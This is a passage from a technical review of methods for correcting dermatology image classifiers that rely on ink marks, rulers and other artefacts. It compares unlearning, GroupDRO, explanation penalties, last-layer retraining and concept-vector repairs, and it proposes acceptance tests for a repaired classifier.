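A method that removes a strong artificial shortcut can apparently harm a network that has only a weak one. In another experiment from the same paper, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei added ink heads to a larger network, trained it on data they had not skewed and tested it on five other sets of images. Learning Not to Learn, which had the highest AUC on the marked Heidelberg pictures, lowered the AUC on four of the five sets, including a drop from 0.853 to 0.731 on a set of 100 dermoscopic images. Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC on three sets, lowered it on one and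 left one unchanged.

Attia and Mukherjee had no success either when they used gradient reversal to train a network to ignore skin tone. In a single training run, that network was 73.4% accurate on the repainted images, while their ordinary network averaged 74.5%.

### Trap sets and a negative result

Before Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's study, Bissoto and colleagues tried to make a network unlearn seven artefacts at once, in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* They designed a harder test, the trap set, in which the links between artefacts and diagnosis are strengthened in the training images and reversed in the test images. For example, if rulers are associated with melanoma in training, they are associated with benign lesions in the test. A network that relies on such links can score below 0.5.

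The researchers used their hand-labelled ISIC images. They first trained a network to diagnose lesions. Then they added seven heads, one for each artefact, and continued training with reversed gradients, a method called Learning Not to Learn. For comparison, they trained networks on images with identical backgrounds. They tested the networks on the trap set and, where possible, on dermoscopic and clinical images from the Atlas.

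| Network | Method | Trap test AUC | Atlas dermoscopic AUC | Atlas clinical AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | Same background in every image | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | Seven unlearning heads | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | Ordinary training | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Same background in every image | 0.558 | 0.724 | not tested |
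| ResNet-152 | Seven unlearning heads | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

With ResNet-18, unlearning improved all three results, but it only raised the trap test score to the level of random guessing. The larger ResNet-152 did not do much better on that test. It scored higher on the clinical Atlas images, but the comparison did not include a ResNet-152 trained without unlearning, so the higher score could come from the network's design rather than from unlearning.

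Bissoto and colleagues concluded that unlearning was not ready for this problem. In their view, this was because the network's features had entangled the artefacts with the diagnosis. Identical backgrounds did not solve the problem either, because hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion. They also tried adding training images, enlarging the artefact heads and attaching them to a later layer, but none of these helped.

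Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the study never tested the seven heads separately, so one or two of them may have caused the negative result. Their own experiments make this plausible. When they combined one type of head for the imaging device with another type for ink, the AUC was lower than the ordinary network's on all five test sets, in one case 0.573 compared with 0.819. Their better result with a single ink head still doesn't refute the negative finding, because they didn't use a trap set and they gave the network one artefact to unlearn instead of seven.

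### Training for the worst group

Two years later, Bissoto's group had more success with the method in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*. They sorted the training images into groups by artefact and diagnosis and trained the network to do well on the group where it did worst, without trying to erase anything from the features.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. The group method, known as GroupDRO, minimises the largest of the group averages:

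*objective* = max over groups *g* of (*average loss in group g*)

The scores in the invented archive show why this matters for ink, if we assume that all the nevi and melanomas score like the two example lesions from the section on training.

| Group | Images | Score | Loss per image | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked melanoma | 300 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Unmarked melanoma | 700 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 68% |
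| Marked nevus | 50 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Unmarked nevus | 950 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21% |

Marked nevi have the highest loss per image, but they are so rare that they contribute only 6% of the total loss. Ordinary training can therefore leave their loss high. GroupDRO concentrates training on them until another group, probably the unmarked melanomas, has the highest loss. The classifier's weight on ink causes part of the loss in both groups, so lowering it helps both.

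Seven artefacts can occur in 128 combinations, which gives 256 possible groups for two diagnoses. More than 90 of these groups contained training images. The researchers used artefact labels predicted by their earlier classifiers, so GroupDRO can work without perfect labels. They also penalised large weights more strongly and stopped training early to keep the network from memorising the smallest groups.

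They trained on 12,360 images from the ISIC 2019 set and tested on a trap set at different strengths. At full strength, the AUCs were:

| Method | Trap test AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| Hiding the most influential features during training | 0.59 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 |
| GroupDRO, with backgrounds removed from the test images | 0.74 |

The second method needs no artefact labels. At each step it sets the features with the largest gradients to zero, so the network has to learn from the others. It brought almost no improvement.

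The researchers removed the backgrounds by replacing everything outside the lesion with random coloured noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame. This alone raised the ordinary network's AUC above 0.72, and adding GroupDRO raised it only slightly further, to 0.74. So the network had learned useful features of the lesion even from heavily skewed data, but relied on the artefacts instead when they were visible.

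#### How much of this concerns ink

GroupDRO is a partial answer to the negative result of 2020, since it clearly beat ordinary training on a trap set. But ink was only a small part of that test. With the trap at full strength, the correlation with melanoma was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in the test for rulers, but only 0.10 and −0.11 for ink.

Such a small correlation can still matter for marked lesions. If about 2.3% of the images contain ink and a fifth show melanoma, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.4, and the best ink weight is 1.2. But ink alone would give an AUC of only about 0.52, because most images have none. The improvement from 0.58 to 0.68 therefore provides considerable evidence about rulers, dark corners and hair, but almost none about ink. Assessing ink would require separate results for marked nevi and marked melanomas.

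There is some reason to expect a problem in that subgroup. Bissoto's group cites an analysis of the ISIC 2019 competition in which ink particularly harmed melanoma classification by the top-ranked entries.

The four outside test sets give only a little more evidence. One of them, PAD-UFES-20, has 531 phone photographs, some of which show ink. On this set, GroupDRO combined with background removal did consistently better than ordinary training. But removing the background also removes most of the ink, so the result doesn't show that the network had learned to ignore ink. On the other three sets, the combination did worse than ordinary training.

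GroupDRO without background removal helped on the PH2 images, which have dark corners like those in the training set. It did not help on the dermoscopic Atlas images, where dark corners are rare and the rulers look different. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to ignore the specific artefacts in their training images rather than to rely on the lesion. If so, kinds of ink marks that were missing from the training images may still affect a network's predictions.

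GroupDRO scored below ordinary training on the mildest trap sets, where the shortcut is weak, partly because the ordinary network could use artefacts that still predicted the correct diagnosis. Its settings are also hard to choose, since a random validation sample contains the same shortcut as the training images. When the researchers used information from the test set to choose the settings, GroupDRO reached 0.77. A developer can't legitimately tune on the test set, but a separate validation set of paired ink images would serve the same purpose.

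### Penalising explanations

A more direct approach is to tell the network which pixels should not matter. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, added a penalty to the loss for this. Applied to ink, it would be

*loss* = *diagnosis loss* + λ × |*contribution of the ink pixels*|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure the contribution, they used contextual decomposition, a calculation that follows the chosen pixels through the network. At each layer it splits the output into a part due to those pixels and a part due to everything else. If a nevus has log-odds of 1.5, for example, the ink might contribute 2.1 and the rest of the picture −0.6. The penalty pushes the 2.1 towards zero, and a score based on the other part would correctly call the lesion benign.

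The researchers tested coloured patches, not ink, on 21,654 ISIC images. A program found the patches by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from light skin. Like Nauta and colleagues, the researchers used VGG16 and trained only its final layers. They also tried an older penalty on the gradients of the marked pixels. The AUCs are averages over three training runs.

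| Training | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty gave the highest AUC, but only by 0.01 over leaving out the patched images. More importantly, no patches appeared beside malignant lesions in the test, so these AUCs don't measure whether a patch would still cause the network to miss a cancer. The penalised network's saliency maps highlighted the patches less, which is encouraging, but the network still needs to be tested on malignant images with patches inserted, as Nauta and colleagues did.

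The gradient penalty made the network much worse. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented them from trying many settings, so the comparison may understate how well the penalty works. But the gradient can be zero over a mark that affects the score, as in the earlier example of a network that counts violet pixels, and then the penalty would not discourage the network from using the mark.

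This method needs an outline of every ink mark, which takes more work than labelling whole images. A segmentation network could draw the outlines, but if it misses faded ink, the classifier can still use that ink. If it mistakes a melanoma's pigment for ink, the penalty trains the classifier to ignore a real sign of cancer, so the developer should exclude the lesion from the penalty, as with inpainting.

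### When another artefact takes the place of ink

A network trained to ignore ink has to rely on other features, which may not be part of the lesion. Using ink during training can reduce how much a network learns about other features. A network that ignores ink therefore learns more from the marked melanomas about pigment and border, but also about a ruler if there is one in the picture.

A classifier trained to ignore ink could easily rely on rulers instead. In the ISIC 2019 images, before Bissoto's group strengthened any correlations, the correlation with melanoma was 0.14 for rulers and 0.12 for dark corners, compared with 0.02 for ink. Doctors who mark a worrying lesion may well measure it too, in which case many marked melanomas would also show a ruler.

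The evidence that training a network to ignore one artefact makes it rely on another is indirect. The flat backgrounds in the early version of CAMEO replaced one shortcut with another. Bissoto's group found a few melanomas where the ordinary network's saliency map highlighted the lesion and the GroupDRO network's map highlighted an artefact, although the opposite was much more common. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had the images for a direct test, since they had also added rulers to the Heidelberg lesions, but they reported results for the networks with ink heads only on ink and for those with ruler heads only on rulers.

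A developer can run the missing test by comparing how much a ruler changes the log-odds of the same lesions in the ordinary network and in the network trained to ignore ink. Dark corners and coloured patches need the same comparison. If rulers affect the second network more, the developer can form GroupDRO groups from ink, rulers and diagnosis together, which makes eight groups instead of four. Each additional artefact doubles the number of groups, and marked images are already scarce. The 52 marked melanomas in the Heidelberg count would average 26 per group after one such split and 13 after two, few enough for a network to memorise.

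## Repairing a trained classifier without training it again from the start

Most of the methods in the previous section need the original training images and the means to train on them again. A research group may have a network's weights but not its training images, and a developer may have built the classifier on a large pretrained model that would cost too much to retrain. Both can still change the last step of the calculation or correct the activations before it. These repairs need access to the weights, so the manufacturer of a device can make them but a clinic that bought it usually can't.

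### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, which computes the weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b* from the list *h*. The developer leaves every earlier layer unchanged, runs a small set of images through the network once, saves *h* for each image, and fits a new *w* and *b* by logistic regression. The set contains equal numbers of marked melanomas, marked nevi, unmarked melanomas and unmarked nevi, so ink does not predict the diagnosis within the set. The method works only if the earlier layers have already learned features that distinguish melanomas from nevi.

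Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on ISIC images with coloured patches, not ink. Their network had trained on 16,359 images in which only benign lesions had patches, as in the patch experiment by Nauta and colleagues. They then retrained the last layer on 240 images, 60 from each of four groups: benign and malignant lesions, with and without patches. They made the malignant images with patches by pasting the patches in. The table shows the share of test images each version classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

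| Test images | Original network | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, original patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network detects many more cancers, but this may have little to do with patches. About 12% of the lesions in the original training set were malignant, compared with half in the retraining set. By Bayes' rule, that change alone adds about ln(14,445 / 1,914) = 2.02 to the log-odds of every lesion, so a lesion that used to score 0.12 would now score 0.50. Lowering the original network's threshold to 0.12 might have detected many of the same cancers, but it would also have caused more false alarms on benign lesions without patches. A developer who balances the retraining set should subtract 2.02 from *b*, or choose a new threshold, before comparing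 the two versions.

Pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion made almost no difference to the original network (64.4% and 65.0%), but it made the network that Nauta and colleagues trained miss most cancers. After retraining, a pasted patch raised the share of cancers detected by 13 percentage points, possibly because every patch beside a malignant lesion was pasted and every patch beside a benign one was real. If the network could distinguish pasted patches from real ones, the new last layer could have learned that a pasted patch means cancer. Adding digital ink to images of only one diagnosis would carry the same risk.

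Le and colleagues also found that retraining set 96% of the weights to zero, including those for some numbers in *h* that responded mainly to patches. But it kept nonzero weights for some numbers that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can change how much weight such a number gets, but it can't separate the number's response to the lesion from its response to the patch. After retraining, the heatmaps for some images still highlighted the patch.

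No study has established how many inked images the method needs. At 60 images per group, it would need 60 marked melanomas and 60 marked nevi, but the Heidelberg team found only 52 marked melanomas in the whole ISIC Archive of the time. Photographing 60 melanomas and 60 nevi before and after a doctor marks them would supply all 240 images. The melanomas and the nevi would then both have real ink, and its presence would not depend on how the lesions look.

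### Removing the ink direction

The second kind of repair uses the ink direction given by a concept activation vector. *Projection* moves every image to the same position along that direction. If *a* is the list of activations for an image, *v* is the ink vector with length 1 and *m* is the average list for unmarked images, the corrected list is

*a*′ = *a* − [*v* · (*a* − *m*)] *v*

The rest of the network then continues from *a*′. This needs no training, only enough marked and unmarked images to estimate *v* and *m*.

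Projection can also remove evidence about the lesion. Take the earlier example of a layer with one activation for melanoma and one for ink, but suppose that this network does use the ink:

*log-odds* = 4 × *lesion activation* + 2.1 × *ink activation* − 2

Images with the same mix of diagnoses in both groups give the ink vector (0, 1). The unbalanced images in that example gave (0.51, 0.86), which points partly towards melanoma.

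| Invented lesion | Score before repair | After projection with (0, 1) | After projection with (0.51, 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked nevus | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Marked nevus | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Unmarked melanoma | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Marked melanoma | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.31 |

Both vectors remove the false alarm on the marked nevus. But the mixed vector also reduces the lesion's effect on the log-odds from 4 to 2.0 and reverses the effect of ink, from +2.1 to −1.2. After this change, the network misses the marked melanoma at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who tested the repair only on nevi would not see this error.

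The developer can avoid this error by estimating the vector within one diagnosis, for example by subtracting the average for unmarked nevi from the average for marked nevi. That doesn't help if the network uses the same activation for two things, such as violet ink and the blue-gray pigment of some melanomas, because removing that activation removes both signals. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, call such losses "collateral damage". One remedy they discuss is to correct only images that meet a condition, such as the vector detecting the artefact. This spares the unmarked melanoma in the example, but the marked one still scores 0.31. Faint ink that the vector doesn't detect would affect the classifier as before.

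Instead of changing the activations, the developer can briefly train the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to ink:

*loss* = *diagnosis loss* + λ × (∇*S*(*a*) · *v*)²

The term in brackets is the directional derivative from the section on looking inside a classifier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike projection, the penalty lets the network adjust its other weights to make up for the loss of ink, but it needs an equally good vector. With the mixed vector, the network in the example could bring the penalty to zero by keeping the lesion weight at 4 and changing the ink weight from 2.1 to −2.4. Ink would then count as evidence against melanoma.

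### What the experiments on skin images tested

Researchers have tried these repairs on several artefacts in ISIC images, but only one experiment measured a repair for ink. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied projection to a VGG-16 network because of the "colorful band-aids" beside some benign lesions in the ISIC 2019 images. These band-aids are probably the coloured patches of the earlier experiments.

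The ink result comes from *Reveal to Revise* by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023). They used the ink vector to outline the ink in each picture and then penalised the gradient of the output at those pixels, rather than using projection or a penalty on the vector itself. They trained only the last layers of a VGG-16 network for ten more rounds, first to correct it for ink, then also for band-aids and finally also for rulers. To test the correction, they cut ink marks out of some pictures and pasted them into all the test pictures.

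| Corrected for | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, ink in every image | Share of relevance on the ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.1% | 71.8% | 18.4% |
| Ink | 80.0% | 72.2% | 13.1% |
| Ink and band-aids | 79.7% | 72.3% | 12.8% |
| Ink, band-aids and rulers | 79.9% | 72.4% | 14.6% |

Pasting ink into the images lowered the original network's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. Correcting for ink recovered 0.4 of those points, which means about ten more of the roughly 2,500 test images were classified correctly. The share of relevance, which measures how much of the network's output a heatmap attributes to the ink, fell by more than a quarter, so the improvement looks much bigger in the heatmaps than in the classifications.

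Some of the 8.3 points may have been impossible to recover, because a pasted mark can cover part of the lesion. The accuracy figure covers all eight diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many nevi were misclassified as melanoma because of the ink. Still, this is the most direct evidence on repairing a network's response to ink, and the benefit was close to zero.

Pahde and colleagues tested projection only on band-aids and on text that they had inserted into a tenth of the melanoma training images. With band-aids pasted into every test image, projection raised the accuracy of VGG-16 from 71.5% to 73.0% but lowered that of a second network, ResNet-18, from 76.8% to 75.9%. With the text in every test image, projection left VGG-16's accuracy unchanged at 19.1%. The researchers concluded that the text was too strong a signal for this network, and that training only the last layer was not enough to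 teach it another way to diagnose the lesions.

The 2025 study by the same group trained networks on ISIC 2019 images with an artificial microscope circle in a fifth of the melanoma pictures. For VGG-16, the results included:

| Repair | Accuracy, no circle | Accuracy, circle in every image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Penalty on the pixels, exact outlines | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Penalty on the pixels, outlines drawn by the vector | 0.81 | 0.73 |
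| Penalty on the vector | 0.82 | 0.64 |

These gains are far larger than the gain for ink, but the original fault was also far larger, and the circles all looked much the same. Outlines made using the vector worked as well as exact ones, which would save a lot of work if this were also true for pen marks.

With VGG-16, projection did poorly on images containing the circle. Pahde and colleagues think this is because projection takes away one way of diagnosing a lesion without letting the network learn another. In a test on chest X-rays, some of which they had artificially changed in brightness, projection sharply reduced VGG-16's accuracy even on unaltered images. For ResNet-50, the penalty on the vector was the best repair on every measure they used. A developer who can run a short round of training should therefore probably try a penalty before projection.

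### Adding noise along a direction

A third approach makes the unwanted feature unreliable while the last layer trains. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used it to correct a classifier's response to reddish images. Their experiment concerned hue, not ink.

Researchers trained a linear classifier on top of WhyLesion-CLIP, a large image-text model for skin lesions that they left unchanged, to separate 3,629 melanomas from 4,000 other lesions in the ISIC 2019 images. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down the model's list of numbers for each image into a few components from a large dictionary, and found that one influential component responded to a red hue. Red made the classifier less likely to label a lesion as melanoma. When the researchers increased the red in the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on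 the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

To repair this, they took the non-melanoma images and subtracted the average list for those with little red from the average for those with a lot. Then they trained a new linear classifier after shifting each image's list *x* by a random amount along that direction *u*:

*x*′ = *x* + α(*r* − 0.5)*u*

Here *r* is a random number between 0 and 1, and α, which they set to 0.5, controls the size of the shifts. Increasing the red now lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

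The noise works much like a penalty. For an image with score *p*, it adds roughly

*p*(1 − *p*) × α² × (*w*·*u*)² / 24

to the average loss, so training reduces the classifier's sensitivity to *u*. Doubling α makes this pressure four times as strong. Dreyer and colleagues found, accordingly, that larger values made the classifier more stable when they changed the red.

The 20.6-point drop in accuracy may overstate how much the classifier relied on the background. The researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum of 255. Bare skin with a red value of 220 can therefore rise only to 255, but a brown lesion with a value of 90 rises to 180. This reddened many lesions much more than the skin around them, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the lesion's own colour changed.

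For ink, the developer could use the difference between marked and unmarked nevi as *u*. Like the red direction, it would come from lesions that aren't melanomas, so it would avoid the mixed vector in the example. With α at 0.5, the shifts would reach a quarter of the average difference that ink makes, in either direction, and with α at 2 they would reach all of it. Nobody appears to have tested this on ink, and a violet line in one part of the picture may not shift the activations as consistently as a red tint over all of it.

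A related method in *Reveal to Revise* adds the artefact's direction to every image during further training. It raised the accuracy of one network, EfficientNet-B0, from 30.2% to 79.4% on images with the inserted text, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on unaltered images. VGG-16's accuracy on images with the inserted text rose only from 19.1% to 21.0%. A repair that works on one network may fail on another, even when the artefact and the training images are the same.

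### What people have to decide

Software can find a direction or a group of similar images, but a person has to decide whether it represents an artefact. In the 2025 study, Pahde and colleagues grouped the melanoma images by how ResNet-50 reached its answers and looked for parts of the network that behaved unusually. One group of internal features responded to a "blueish tint", which they listed among the artefacts. These features might respond to smeared ink, the pigment of some melanomas, or both, so a dermatologist should look at the images that activate them most strongly before anyone changes the network.

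The same network had a cluster of inked images among the benign keratoses, which are harmless thickened growths, so ink may have supported that diagnosis too. In a classifier with several diagnoses, a developer who checks only the melanoma score could miss this, and the repair may have to reduce ink's effect on several outputs.

People can also improve the vector. The developer computes it from a few marked images and ranks all the other images by *v*·*a*. Someone then inspects the top of the list, corrects the labels and computes the vector again. For ink, this found an image with a barely visible mark that the original labels had missed. The procedure could help a developer collect enough marked melanomas for retraining, although it would tend to find marks that the network already recognises.

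The developer should confirm the fault with a paired test before starting a repair. If the vector has given a false positive, like those Rane and colleagues found, removing it would fix nothing and could make the classifier worse in other ways.

### Acceptance tests for a repaired classifier

A developer should decide in advance what result would count as a pass, and test the original and repaired classifiers on the same lesions, none of which were used in the repair. Low sensitivity to the ink vector isn't enough to pass, because the repair may have reduced only that sensitivity and left other effects of ink in place.

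The repair is judged mainly by the paired test described earlier. The number of flipped predictions should fall to about the number seen across repeated photographs of unmarked lesions. Testing melanomas is as important as testing nevi, because a faulty projection can make the classifier treat ink as a sign of a benign lesion.

The developer should next test whether the repaired classifier still performs as well as the original on unmarked lesions, which are most of what a clinic sees. The first step is to compare the two AUCs, which shows whether the repair damaged the ranking of the lesions. The developer should then set a new threshold on separate images with a realistic share of melanomas.

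Sensitivity at that threshold needs a separate check, with enough melanomas to detect a loss that would matter. The Heidelberg experiment had 23 melanomas. About 160 would give an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of five percentage points, if 5% of melanomas change category between the two versions, half in each direction.

The developer should also run paired tests for rulers, patches and dark corners, in case the repaired network relies on them more than before, and should repeat the ink test after any later repair. In the 2023 experiment, the share of relevance on the ink rose from 12.8% to 14.6% when the researchers then corrected the network for rulers, although accuracy on images with ink did not fall. A trap set can show whether several artefacts together still mislead the network. Earlier attempts at unlearning artefacts failed this test in 2020.

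Finally, the developer should repeat the paired test at a hospital that uses different pens and cameras and supplied no images for the original training or the repair. If the classifier passed the earlier test but fails this one, the developer can add some of the new hospital's images to the retraining set, but will then need another hospital for the next test.
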